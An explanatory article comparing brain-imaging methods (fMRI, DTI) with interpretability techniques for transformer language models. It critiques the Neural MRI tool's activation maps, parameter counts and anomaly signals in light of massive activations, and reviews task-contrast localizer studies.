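# Scanning Language Models with fMRI- and DTI-Style Methods

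## Brain scans, transformers and the idea of scanning a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Anyone with the model's weights can record every number it computes while making a prediction, but working out what those numbers mean is much harder. Interpretability, the field that tries to do this, has repeatedly borrowed from brain imaging, which faces a similar problem. Some borrowings are only words, such as "scan" and "MRI", while others are experimental designs. Neural MRI, a tool from 2026, pairs each of a suite of medical scan types with a way of examining a model. To judge these borrowings, readers need to know roughly what a brain scanner measures and what happens inside a language model when it processes a sentence.

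### What brain scanners measure

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) places the body in a strong magnetic field and picks up the signals that hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water, give off after a radio pulse. Functional MRI (fMRI) works because blood changes its magnetic behaviour as it gives up oxygen. According to *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026), when neurons in a region become active, local blood flow rises by 30–50% but oxygen consumption rises by only 10–15%, so the region ends up with more oxygenated blood than before. Deoxygenated blood disturbs the magnetic field and weakens the signal, so flushing it out makes the region slightly brighter, typically by 0.6–0.8%.

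The brightening peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and fades over about the next ten seconds. It tracks a region's incoming signals and local processing more closely than it tracks the spikes that neurons send to distant regions. A bright spot on a brain fMRI map therefore marks a change in blood supply, which is a slow and indirect sign of neural activity.

Since the change is so small, its absolute level is of little use, and researchers compare conditions instead. In a block design a volunteer might tap their fingers for 30 seconds, rest for 30 seconds, and repeat. Software then fits a regression to each voxel, the small cube of tissue that serves as a three-dimensional pixel:

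Y = Xβ + ε

Here Y is the voxel's signal over time, X holds the time course that the task should produce (along with nuisances such as head movement), β is the weights that the regression estimates, and ε is the error. A statistical test on β shows whether the voxel responded more to tapping than to rest. This comparison is called a contrast, and its meaning depends on the control condition as much as on the task. For example, comparing tapping with rest picks up attention to the instructions as well as movement. Researchers also run the test on tens of thousands of voxels per brain, so some voxels will pass by chance unless the researchers correct for the number of tests. Work on language models has the same problem.

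Diffusion tensor imaging, or brain DTI, measures something quite different, the random movement of water. Le Bihan (2026), in *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain*, gives the scale: in 50 milliseconds a water molecule travels some 10–20 micrometres, about the size of a cell. Its movement therefore carries information about structures far smaller than a voxel, which is millimetres across. In white matter, where nerve fibres run in bundles, water moves more easily along the bundle than across it. The scanner applies a magnetic gradient in some direction g, and the signal drops more the further water moves in that direction:

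S(b) / S(0) = exp(−b · gᵀDg)

The number b is the strength of the diffusion weighting, and D is the diffusion tensor, a symmetric 3 by 3 matrix for each voxel. The matrix has six independent entries, so the scan needs at least six directions, plus one image with little or no weighting. *A hitchhiker's guide to diffusion tensor imaging* (Soares, Marques and colleagues, 2013) recommends about 30 directions as a compromise between quality and scanning time.

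Diagonalising D gives three perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors) and the rate of diffusion along each (the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃). Together they describe an ellipsoid, which is shaped like a cigar where the fibres are parallel and like a ball where water moves equally in all directions. The average of the eigenvalues is the mean diffusivity, MD. The most common summary of the shape is fractional anisotropy, FA:

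FA = √( (3/2) · [(λ₁ − MD)² + (λ₂ − MD)² + (λ₃ − MD)²] / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²) )

FA runs from 0 for a ball to 1 for diffusion along a single line. For example, a voxel with eigenvalues of 1.7, 0.3 and 0.3 has an MD of about 0.77 and an FA of about 0.80, so its diffusion is strongly directional. The first eigenvector gives the direction of the cigar, which FA does not measure.

Tractography joins these local directions into long paths. An algorithm starts from seed points, steps from voxel to voxel along the main eigenvector, and stops where FA falls too low (typically below 0.1–0.3) or the path turns too sharply (more than 40–70 degrees). The resulting lines are reconstructions, not nerve fibres, and Le Bihan warns against reading the images as photographs of the brain's wiring. Where two bundles cross inside one voxel, a single ellipsoid cannot represent both, so the algorithm may miss a real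 tract or draw one that does not exist.

### A transformer's forward pass

Almost all the language models that interpretability researchers scan are transformers. A forward pass is one run of a transformer from input text to prediction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "The capital of France is" makes five. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. This vector is the starting point of the token's residual stream, the running total to which every later part of the model adds its output. The model then passes the streams through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers:

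x′ = x + Attention(x and the streams of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Information moves between tokens only through attention. Each attention sublayer contains several heads. A head compares the current token's vector with itself and with the vectors of earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted sum of transformed versions of these vectors to the current token's stream. This is how the stream at "is" can pick up information from the stream at "France".

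The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neuron activations. Ferrando and colleagues report an interpretation of the MLP as a memory, in which each neuron detects a pattern in the stream and adds a stored vector when it finds one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, describes attention as moving information between words and the MLPs as the part researchers often credit with more abstract processing. This division is a useful first approximation, though individual models may depart from it.

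Each attention or MLP sublayer counts as one component here. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and so 24 components, from blocks.0.attn to blocks.11.mlp in the usual notation, which numbers layers from zero.

Modern transformers also normalise the vector before each component receives it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Meta's Llama models use a variant that skips the subtraction. Doubling every number in a residual stream would therefore leave the next component's input essentially unchanged. The size of a vector may not reflect its importance, because a large activation need not have a proportionally large effect on later computation.

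After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's stream by one more matrix to obtain a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and in the example the interesting question is how much of the probability goes to "Paris". Because each component only ever adds to the stream, the sum can be taken apart again:

logits = (initial vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs) × output matrix

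If we treat the scale factor in the final normalisation as fixed, each component contributes directly to the score for "Paris". However, the formula leaves out indirect effects. A first-layer component may add almost nothing to the score directly but still produce output that every later component needs.

Researchers can read a model's activations directly, whereas fMRI measures brain activity through blood flow, with a delay of several seconds. There is also almost no noise, since the same prompt produces the same numbers again, so there is much less reason to average over repeated blocks. Researchers still need a control condition. If a layer is highly active on "The capital of France is", they cannot tell from the recording alone whether this has to do with France, with capitals, or with the layer being active on every sentence.

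### Observing activations and intervening on them

A researcher can record a model's activations or change them, and the two methods support different conclusions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make this difference precise using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Observation supports claims that A is associated with B. Intervention supports claims that changing A changes B. Counterfactual claims are about what would have happened in a single case if A had been different. Evidence at one level of the hierarchy is not enough to support a claim at a higher level.

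Their running example is refusal, in which a model declines to answer a harmful request. Suppose the activations at some layer predict very accurately whether the model will refuse. Refusal can then be decoded from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer produces it, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both the activations and the answer. To rule that out, the researcher has to replace the activations and see whether the refusal rate changes. Even if it does, the result holds only for the prompts and replacements tested, and other parts of the model might also be able to produce refusal.

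Two interventions are standard. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or its average to see what the model loses. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another, for instance from a run on "France" into a run on "Poland", and measures how the output changes. Neither changes the model's weights.

Recent work suggests that the distinction often matters in practice. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) proposes a five-stage procedure for studying features, the patterns of activation that researchers associate with concepts. It reports that features that look important by correlation are only partly causal. The features that respond most selectively are often not the ones that most affect the output. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) similarly criticizes research on models that reason in internal vectors instead of words for inferring mechanisms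 from patterns researchers could read out, without testing whether the model's performance depended on them.

Brain fMRI and brain DTI both observe the inside of the brain without manipulating it. An fMRI experiment does manipulate the task, so it can establish that finger tapping raises the signal in a region, but not that activity in the region causes the fingers to move. Brain DTI does not need a task. A tool named after these methods is therefore associated with observation, whether or not its own measurements are observational.

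### From metaphor to tool

*Representation Engineering* (2023) introduced Linear Artificial Tomography, or LAT, and explicitly modelled it on neuroimaging. In a "LAT scan", the researcher designs a stimulus and a task, collects the neural activity, and fits a linear model to it. To study a concept such as truthfulness, the researcher shows the model texts that vary in truthfulness, asks it how much truthfulness each contains, and by default records the activations at the last token. The method closely parallels task-based brain fMRI, which also depends on well-chosen stimuli. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025), which applies the approach to program code, still introduces LAT as a tool for scanning a model's "brain".

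In March 2025, Fortune (2025) brought the comparison to a general readership by likening a new research tool from the AI company Anthropic to the fMRI scans that neuroscientists use on people. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a "brain scan" of advanced models a goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hopes for a checkup with a high chance of revealing problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses in safeguards. Developers would use it as a doctor uses MRI, scanning a model, treating it, then scanning again to see whether the treatment is working. Amodei bets strongly that interpretability will get there within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

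Amodei, who heads a company that does this research, uses the essay to argue for investing in it, and he is fairly open about how far it still has to go. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one of its mid-sized models, but he guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. His evidence that models can be diagnosed this way was one exercise in which a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. He also uses "MRI" loosely, to cover finding features, tracing how they act on one another, and artificially strengthening them to change what the model does, although the last of these is not imaging.

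Part of the field has since moved towards more modest aims. Joshi and colleagues note a shift during 2025 to "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers judge methods by progress on measurable proxies rather than by whether they explain the model. Neural MRI, by contrast, takes the medical comparison further than any earlier work.

### Neural MRI and its five modes

Neural MRI comes from *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), a long paper that sets out a research programme. Jeong argues that interpretability resembles anatomy before clinical medicine, in that researchers can describe structures inside models with growing precision but have no systematic way to name a condition, tell it from another, and choose a treatment. Jeong has degrees in medicine and public health and a doctorate in biomedical engineering, and is affiliated with DGIST, a science and technology institute in South Korea.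 Neural MRI is the part of the programme that exists as working software. The paper credits an instance of Anthropic's model Claude with developing most of the code and running the case experiments.

The user picks a model, types a prompt and chooses a scan mode, and the results appear in an interface styled after radiologists' viewers. The program is built on TransformerLens, an existing library that gives access to a transformer's activations and can temporarily alter them during a forward pass. The project's page, *Neural MRI Scanner*, describes the program as open source under the permissive MIT licence and lists supported models from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a version of Llama with 8 billion. These are small models with public weights, very different from the systems Amodei has in mind.

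Jeong starts from the premise that radiologists never rely on one kind of image. Different MRI sequences show different properties of the same tissue, and radiologists read them together to make a diagnosis. Neural MRI therefore has five modes, each of which borrows the abbreviation of a medical MRI sequence but uses it to stand for something else.

| Neural MRI mode | Medical namesake | What the mode computes | Needs a prompt? | Observes or intervenes? |
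|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, "Topology Layer 1" | T1-weighted MRI: anatomy, such as grey against white matter | Number of layers and heads, vector size, parameter counts | No | Observes |
| T2, "Tensor Layer 2" | T2-weighted MRI: fluid and swelling | Mean, variance, kurtosis and norm of the weights in each layer | No | Observes |
| fMRI, "functional Model Resonance Imaging" | Brain fMRI: blood oxygenation during a task | Size of activations by layer and token, attention patterns | Yes | Observes |
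| DTI, "Data Tractography Imaging" | Brain DTI: water diffusion along fibre tracts | Change in the output after disturbing the state at each layer and token | Yes | Intervenes |
| FLAIR, "Feature-Level Anomaly Identification & Reporting" | FLAIR: hides the signal of brain fluid so that nearby lesions show | Spread of attention, outlying activations, similarity of adjacent layers, drops in confidence | Yes | Mostly observes, with ablation as a further test |

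Jeong argues that each pairing reflects "a genuine structural correspondence" between what the medical sequence shows about tissue and what the mode shows about a model. Jeong grants that the correspondences are imperfect, but sees the same logic in both fields, because each of several measurements of one object shows something the others miss. The mapping is also meant to carry over a workflow from medical imaging. One starts with the structure (T1), checks the condition of the weights (T2), observes the response to an input (fMRI), traces the flow of information (DTI) and screens for anomalies (FLAIR).

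The shared logic is real but would fit any set of complementary tests, and some modes match their namesakes better than others. The fMRI mode comes closest, since both map activity in response to an input, although the mode records activations directly and the scanner infers activity from blood oxygen. The T1 mode reads the model's specifications and does not measure anything in the way a scanner does. The FLAIR mode combines several statistical alarms and, unlike a FLAIR scan, does not suppress a misleading signal. The project's page advertises it as detecting bias and hallucination, but none of the four signals in the paper measures either directly.

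The DTI pairing is the loosest. Brain DTI estimates a tensor from the movement of water and infers where fibres run, regardless of what the brain is doing. Neural MRI's DTI mode computes no tensor, though other researchers have applied the tensor mathematics to models literally. It disturbs internal states and records how the prediction changes for one prompt. In Pearl's terms this is stronger evidence than brain DTI gives, so the mode's name understates the evidence it provides. Someone who knows the medical method would also expect a map of fixed wiring, but the tool gives the causal importance of states on a single input.

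Jeong claims to contribute a diagnostic procedure that organises existing measurement techniques, but states that Neural MRI cannot diagnose a model by itself, just as a brain MRI cannot diagnose depression. Neural MRI is the first of five layers in Jeong's diagnostic scheme. The second, a behavioural profile of the model, is partly developed, and the other three are still only concepts.

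## Activation maps: the fMRI mode

Neural MRI's fMRI mode maps the size of a model's activations by layer and token. Jeong uses the prompt "The capital of France is" throughout the paper's case studies. Tracing this prompt through the scan shows what the map contains and how much information the scan discards.

### From a prompt to a picture

The scan starts with an ordinary forward pass. Neural MRI is built on TransformerLens, a library that provides named points inside the model where a program can attach a hook, a small function that receives the numbers passing through it. Hooks can alter the numbers, but in this mode they only copy them. According to Jeong, the mode captures the residual stream, the attention probabilities and the MLP's output vectors at every layer.

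In the smallest GPT-2, the prompt's five tokens produce 60 residual stream vectors and 60 MLP vectors, or about 92,000 numbers. The attention probabilities add another 3,600, because each of the 144 heads has a five-by-five table of weights.

To draw a map, the program has to reduce each vector to one number. The usual choice is the Euclidean norm, which is the vector's length:

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

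Here d is the number of entries in the vector, so the vector (3, 4) has a norm of 5. This gives one value a(l, t) for each layer l and token t. The program then has to scale these values to run from 0 to 1, so that it can assign colours to them. Two common ways to do this are:

s(l, t) = a(l, t) / max a

s(l, t) = (a(l, t) − min a) / (max a − min a)

The maximum and minimum here are those of the whole map. For GPT-2, the result is a grid of 12 layers by 5 tokens, and the cell with the largest norm is the brightest.

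Neither Jeong's paper nor the project's page, *Neural MRI Scanner*, gives any of these formulas. The paper's phrase "residual stream magnitudes" most naturally means the norm, but it could also mean an average of absolute values. The scaling is also unclear. A program might scale the whole map together, scale each layer separately, or take logarithms first. Scaling each layer separately would erase differences between layers, and Jeong compares layers, so the scale is presumably common to all of them. But Jeong also describes two of Llama's MLPs as both "reaching maximum activation", which can happen on a common scale only if the two values are nearly equal or the program cuts off values above some ceiling.

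The treatment of attention is a bigger gap. Comparing an attention sublayer with an MLP requires the vector that each adds to the residual stream, but Jeong lists attention probabilities instead of attention outputs. A token's attention probabilities in one head sum to one, so their norm can never exceed 1, while an MLP's output can have a norm in the tens. A map that mixed the two would make the MLPs look dominant in every model. TransformerLens gives access to attention outputs, so Neural MRI may well use them.

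Jeong also does not say whether the published scans included a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. TransformerLens normally adds one in front of the prompt, which would give the map six columns instead of five. For some models, including this token completely changes the map.

The paper's sample report does not settle any of this. It describes a scan of this prompt on a model with GPT-2's dimensions and reports concentrated attention at "positions 0–2 and 5–6". Counting from zero, the prompt ends at position 4, or 5 with a BOS token, so position 6 does not exist. The sample also mentions a strong induction head pattern, which depends on an earlier occurrence of the current token, but no word in the prompt occurs twice. The sample was probably written to illustrate the report's format, not to record a real scan.

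### T1 and T2: scans without a prompt

T1 only reads off a model's specifications, including its parameter count. Even so, Jeong's T1 scan gives 3.205 billion parameters for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, while Google's model card and *Neural MRI Scanner* both give about 2.6 billion.

The difference of about 590 million is almost exactly the number of entries in Gemma-2-2B's embedding matrix, which holds a starting vector of 2,304 numbers for each of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. To save parameters, Gemma-2-2B and many other small models also use their embedding matrix as the output matrix that produces the logits. TransformerLens stores the two uses as separate matrices, so a program that adds up everything in memory will count the shared matrix twice. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B also share their embeddings, and counting the shared matrix twice reproduces Jeong's figures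 for them.

| Model | Jeong's figure | Published size | Shared matrix | Published size plus a second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3,205 million | 2,614 million | 256,000 × 2,304 = 590 million | 3,204 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 billion | 3,213 million | 128,256 × 3,072 = 394 million | 3,607 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.4 billion | 3,086 million | 151,936 × 2,048 = 311 million | 3,397 million |

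Radiologists would call this an artefact, a feature of the image that comes from the scanner rather than the patient. It has little effect on Jeong's conclusions, but it makes the three models look closer in size than they are. Llama is 23% larger than Gemma by the published figures but only 13% larger by Jeong's. The artefact also inflates the embeddings' share of Gemma's parameters from 23% to 37%.

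T2 computes its statistics separately for the attention, MLP and normalisation weights of each layer. The least familiar of them is the kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here μ is the mean of the weights w and σ² is their variance. Normally distributed weights have a kurtosis of 3, and a much higher value means a few weights are far larger than the rest. Jeong treats near-zero variance as a sign of a dead region, and extreme kurtosis or unusual ratios between norms as possible pathology.

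The norm of a matrix depends on both the number and the size of its weights. For weights of similar spread, it grows with the square root of their number. Gemma's embedding matrix has about 28 times as many entries as one of its main MLP matrices (2,304 by 9,216), so its norm would be about five times as high if the weights had the same spread. The embedding layer did dominate Jeong's scan of Gemma, and the automated report marked T2 with a "Warning". Jeong attributes the warning to the architecture, which makes it a false alarm. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of weights would remove the effect of matrix size.

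### Why a large activation may matter little

Bright cells in the fMRI map do not necessarily mark the components that contribute most, for several reasons. The first is that the norm records a vector's length but not its direction, so (3, 4) and (−3, −4) get the same colour. If one component writes the first vector and a later component writes the second, they cancel, so both cells are bright but their net contribution is zero.

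Direction also decides what a vector does to the prediction. With the scale of the final normalisation fixed, a component's direct contribution to the logit for "Paris" is the dot product of its output x with the row u of the output matrix that belongs to "Paris":

contribution = x · u = ‖x‖ ‖u‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. Suppose u has length 1. An output with a norm of 100 at right angles to u adds nothing to the score, while an output with a norm of 5 in the direction of u adds 5. The map would show the first component as twenty times brighter than the second.

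Norms also change with depth for reasons unrelated to the task. The residual stream is a running sum, and unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles, so the squares of their norms roughly add. If the attention and MLP components in each layer of a 26-layer model each wrote a vector of norm 10, the sum of their outputs would have a norm of about 14 after the first layer and about 72 after the last. A map of the residual stream would then brighten steadily with depth, even though every component's output had the same norm. Jeong reports a "smooth gradient from early to late layers" in Gemma as part of a healthy scan. If the map showed the residual stream and the gradient ran upwards, this accumulation could produce it on any prompt.

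Finally, normalisation comes between the size of a vector and its effect. Gemma, Llama and Qwen models all use root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm), the variant without subtraction:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √(average of xᵢ² + ε) ⊙ w

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, w is a learned scale for each entry, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Because of the division, a component's influence depends on the size of its output relative to the stream it joins. An MLP output of norm 30, at right angles to a stream of norm 60, turns the stream by about 27 degrees. The same output turns a stream of norm 600 by about 3 degrees, but it is equally bright on the map.

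### Massive activations

The most serious problem for an activation map is a few enormous activations that appear in almost all large language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that these can be some 100,000 times larger than the others. In Llama 2 7B, they occur only in entries 1415 and 2533 of the vector, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values stay largely the same across texts. Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as bias terms, constants that the model adds to its computation, and that the model cannot function without them.

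*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces these very large activations to one layer in each model studied, across several model families. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7. Before it, the first token's vector is about as large as the others. At layer 7, RMSNorm enlarges the first token's vector more than the rest because it lines up with unusually large entries of the learned weights w. The MLP then amplifies it until it is hundreds or thousands of times larger than its neighbours. The residual stream carries it through the later layers with little change in size or direction.

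Residual connections seem to be essential for this persistence. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested networks without them. Massive activations still arose in early layers, but they mostly did not spread to later ones.

Almost any token triggers massive activations when it comes first in a prompt. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tested every token in each model's vocabulary in that position and found that 99.65% triggered them in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 99.77% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A first token can attend only to itself, so each head gives it a weight of exactly one, and the attention sublayer applies the same transformation to it on every prompt. That transformation pushes nearly any token towards the direction that the MLP amplifies. Full stops and line breaks can end up in the same state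 because, in many early heads, they attend mostly to themselves.

Some models are exceptions, which matters when comparing models. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B's massive activations appear on the first delimiter, such as a full stop, instead of the first token, unless the prompt starts with a BOS token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, the model Jeong uses as a healthy baseline, has massive activations only when the input includes a BOS token.

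A massive activation also shrinks the other entries in its vector before they reach the next component. For example, the vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has a root mean square of 2, so RMSNorm (leaving out w) turns it into (1, 1, 1, 1). If the first entry is 100 instead, the root mean square rises to about 50, and the result is roughly (2, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04). The three ordinary entries still hold the same information, but they are 25 times smaller than they would be without the massive activation. This helps explain why Shi and colleagues found the first token's state nearly identical across quite different inputs.

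These activations are therefore large and important, but a map of them shows almost nothing about the prompt. When Shi and colleagues weakened the effect by masking some of the entries that attention reads, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B improved slightly, from 53.8 to 54.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model may need the token in some form, but apparently not all of its influence.

### How one token can reverse a ranking

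Suppose a user scans a ten-token prompt to see which of two layers is more active. Layer A has a norm of 1,000 on the first token and 10 on each of the other nine. Layer B has a norm of 30 on all ten.

| Summary of the ten norms | Layer A | Layer B | More active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 109 | 30 | A |
| Largest value | 1,000 | 30 | A |
| Mean without the first token | 10 | 30 | B |
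| Median | 10 | 30 | B |

B is three times as active as A on nine out of ten tokens, but A's mean is much higher. The gap shrinks as the prompt gets longer. With n tokens, A's mean is 10 + 990/n, which is 208 for a five-token prompt such as "The capital of France is" and stays above B's mean of 30 until the prompt reaches 50 tokens.

A full map, with one cell per token, avoids averaging but still has to display a wide range of values. Dividing by the maximum gives the first token in layer A a value of 1, the other tokens in A 0.01, and every token in B 0.03. The map would show one bright cell on a black background and hide the difference between the two layers on ordinary tokens. Scaling the logarithms to run from 0 to 1 would instead give 1, 0 and 0.24, which keeps the difference visible. Leaving out the first token would also work, as long as the omission is reported.

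### Llama's first two MLPs

One of Jeong's main findings from the fMRI mode is that activation in Llama-3.2-3B is highest in the first two MLPs, blocks.0.mlp and blocks.1.mlp, and very low in the rest of the model. Jeong concludes that Llama does nearly all of its computation there, and uses this result to compare Llama with Gemma and Qwen. Massive activations could also explain the activation pattern.

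The best evidence for it comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model from the same release. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on sequences of five random tokens without a BOS token. The MLP in block 1 still produced massive activations on the first token. In one example, the cause was a single entry of the MLP's input vector, which had a value of 8.8 while every other entry was below 2 in absolute value. If the 3B model behaves the same way, blocks.1.mlp would appear highly active on any prompt, and scaling by the maximum would make later layers look nearly inactive. Jeong describes a single profile for Llama across factual, logical and creative prompts, as expected if the signal doesn't depend on the prompt.

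The BOS token could account for some of the contrast with Gemma, where the scan showed no hotspots. A scan without a BOS token should show massive activations in Llama and none in Gemma-2-2B.

But this is only a hypothesis, and some of the evidence does not fit it well. TransformerLens normally adds a BOS token, and with one, Gemma should have had a hotspot too. The explanation also requires the map to show what each MLP writes, since a map of the residual stream would stay bright in the layers after block 1. And it covers only one of the two MLPs, because Shi and colleagues find that massive activations arise in one layer per model. If that layer is block 1 in Llama, the peak in blocks.0.mlp must have another cause. When Jeong intervened on Llama, blocks.0.mlp did prove very important, but that does not show that its brightness on the map measured its importance.

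A few more scans would probably settle the question. One could scan Llama-3.2-3B on random tokens, with and without a BOS token, and redraw the map without its first column. If removing that column also removed the peak in blocks.1.mlp, the peak would be weak evidence about how Llama recalls the capital of France.

### FLAIR and false alarms

FLAIR, the screening mode, combines four signals, and massive activations are likely to set off three of them in a healthy model. The first is the entropy of attention, which measures how widely a token spreads its attention:

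H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the weight on token i. With five tokens, H runs from 0, when all the weight is on one token, to about 1.61, when the weight is equal on all five. FLAIR looks for layers near either extreme. But language models routinely put a large share of their attention on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. A token that puts 90% of its attention on the first of five tokens and splits the rest evenly among the other four has an entropy of only about 0.46. Shi and colleagues found that sinks appear in the layer right after the one where massive activations arise.

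The second signal looks for unusually large activations, and massive activations fit that description. The third compares neighbouring layers and treats near-identical representations as a possible collapse. The first token's state barely changes from layer to layer once the massive activation has formed. Other tokens can also look suspicious, because each layer only adds to the existing stream. For example, adding a vector of norm 30 at right angles to a stream of norm 600 leaves a cosine similarity of 0.999 between the old and new streams.

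The fourth signal, a drop in the model's confidence at some token, has a different weakness, because even a good model should be unsure at some tokens. For example, almost any country could follow "The capital of".

Jeong's FLAIR scan of Gemma found "elevated but uniform" anomaly scores in every layer, which Jeong considers normal for a well-trained model on a simple prompt. That may be right, but a score that is elevated throughout a healthy model can't be used for screening without a reference range. Jeong acknowledges that no such ranges exist yet and says the automated severity ratings therefore lean towards flagging findings for human review.

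## Task contrasts: finding units and directions that respond to a task

An activation map of a single prompt has no control condition. Brain fMRI researchers include one and compare the two conditions, a method that can be applied to language models almost unchanged. The comparison also reduces the problem of massive activations, because a unit with a value of about 1,000 on every prompt shows a difference of about zero between two sets of prompts.

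A unit here is one entry in one of the model's activation vectors, such as entry 1415 of the residual stream after the third layer. Units take the place of the voxels in fMRI.

### How a contrast works

The researcher writes two sets of inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the property being studied, then runs the model on every input and records each unit's activation, usually at the last token or averaged over all tokens. For each unit, a statistic measures how much its activations differ between the two sets, and the researcher selects the units whose statistic passes a threshold. Finally, the researcher ablates the selected units and checks whether the model gets worse at the task.

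The usual statistic is Welch's t:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's mean responses to the two sets of inputs, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the set sizes. Suppose a unit responds to four sentences with 2, 3, 4 and 3, and to four control strings with 1, 2, 1 and 2. The means are 3 and 1.5, and the variances are 2/3 and 1/3. The denominator is √(0.167 + 0.083) = 0.5, so t = 1.5/0.5 = 3.0. The regression from brain fMRI gives the same t-value in this case. If X is 1 for sentences and 0 for controls, β is the difference between the means, 1.5.

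For a single unit, a t of 3.0 on so few inputs would be moderately good evidence, since chance would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time. But a model with 8 billion parameters may have 131,072 units in its residual stream, and about 3,500 of them would reach this threshold by chance. Researchers therefore use a much stricter p-value threshold or keep only the highest-ranked units, such as the top 1%. Ranking always produces a list, even if the model processes both sets of inputs identically. The listed units are only candidates until someone shows that the same units are selected again with new inputs, or that ablating them does more harm than ablating other units.

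### A block design on a small model

*On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks* (Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues, 2023) is the most literal translation of a brain fMRI experiment to a language model. The team scanned Galactica-125M, a small model that Meta trained on scientific text, using prompts about political science, medical imaging, paleontology, archeology and pathology. ChatGPT wrote 100 short prompts for each field, plus several sets on other topics. Each experiment alternated eleven "off" blocks of miscellaneous prompts with ten "on" blocks about one field. Each block was a single prompt, which the model continued for up to ten tokens. One control experiment used random words, and another compared two sets of miscellaneous prompts. The team ran the whole series five times with different prompts.

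For every generated token, the software saved 259,744 output values from all parts of the model. A regression then tested whether each value followed the on/off pattern. The corrected threshold for the whole set of tests was 0.0001, so a single value needed a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ or lower.

The two control experiments activated very few outputs. Each field activated its own set, with the most overlap between medical imaging and pathology. To check reliability, Nencka and colleagues set one run aside and defined each field's network as the outputs active in at least three of the other four runs. They then measured what share of each network was active in the run they had set aside. The network with the highest share matched the true field in all five cases.

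A prompt's topic therefore produces a pattern that recurs with new prompts. But the network may be tracking vocabulary rather than specialist knowledge, because prompts about pathology contain words about disease. The regression also treats each token as a separate observation, although the ten tokens that follow a prompt depend on one another. An experiment with up to 210 data points contains only 21 prompts, so the p-values are too small. The study included no ablation, so it is unclear whether the model uses these outputs when it writes about pathology.

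Since a model responds without delay or noise, it has little need for blocks, and later studies mostly compared two sets of inputs directly.

### The language network

Neuroscientists often identify a brain region by its function rather than its location, using a short standard experiment called a localizer. The localizer for language compares sentences with lists of pronounceable non-words, and the areas that respond more to sentences make up the person's language network. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to 18 language models.

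The team gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the output of every layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 in total. They defined a model's language network as the units with the highest t-values, typically the top 1%, which is about 1,300 units in Llama 3 8B.

They then ablated these units in ten models and compared the results with ablating the same number of other units, chosen at random in three separate draws. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B repeated the word "fool" when its language units were removed, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were removed. Removing language units amounting to just 0.125% of all units caused a large drop in performance on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding. The effect size was 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random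 units.

Sentences differ from non-words in both vocabulary and grammar, so the localizer alone cannot separate a unit's response to vocabulary from its response to grammar. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the selected units on four kinds of new material: sentences, scrambled real words, "Jabberwocky" sentences with real grammar but invented content words, and scrambled non-words. Human language areas respond most to the sentences and least to the scrambled non-words, with the other two in between. The model units showed a similar pattern and also responded more to ordinary language than to equations or computer code.

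The ablation comparison with random units is solid evidence that the selected units matter more than typical ones, but not that they matter for language in particular, because units that the model needs for every task would pass the same test. In people, damage confined to the language network leaves arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that their models show no such separation. A model without its language units cannot understand its instructions, so it fails every task given as text.

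### Localizers for reasoning

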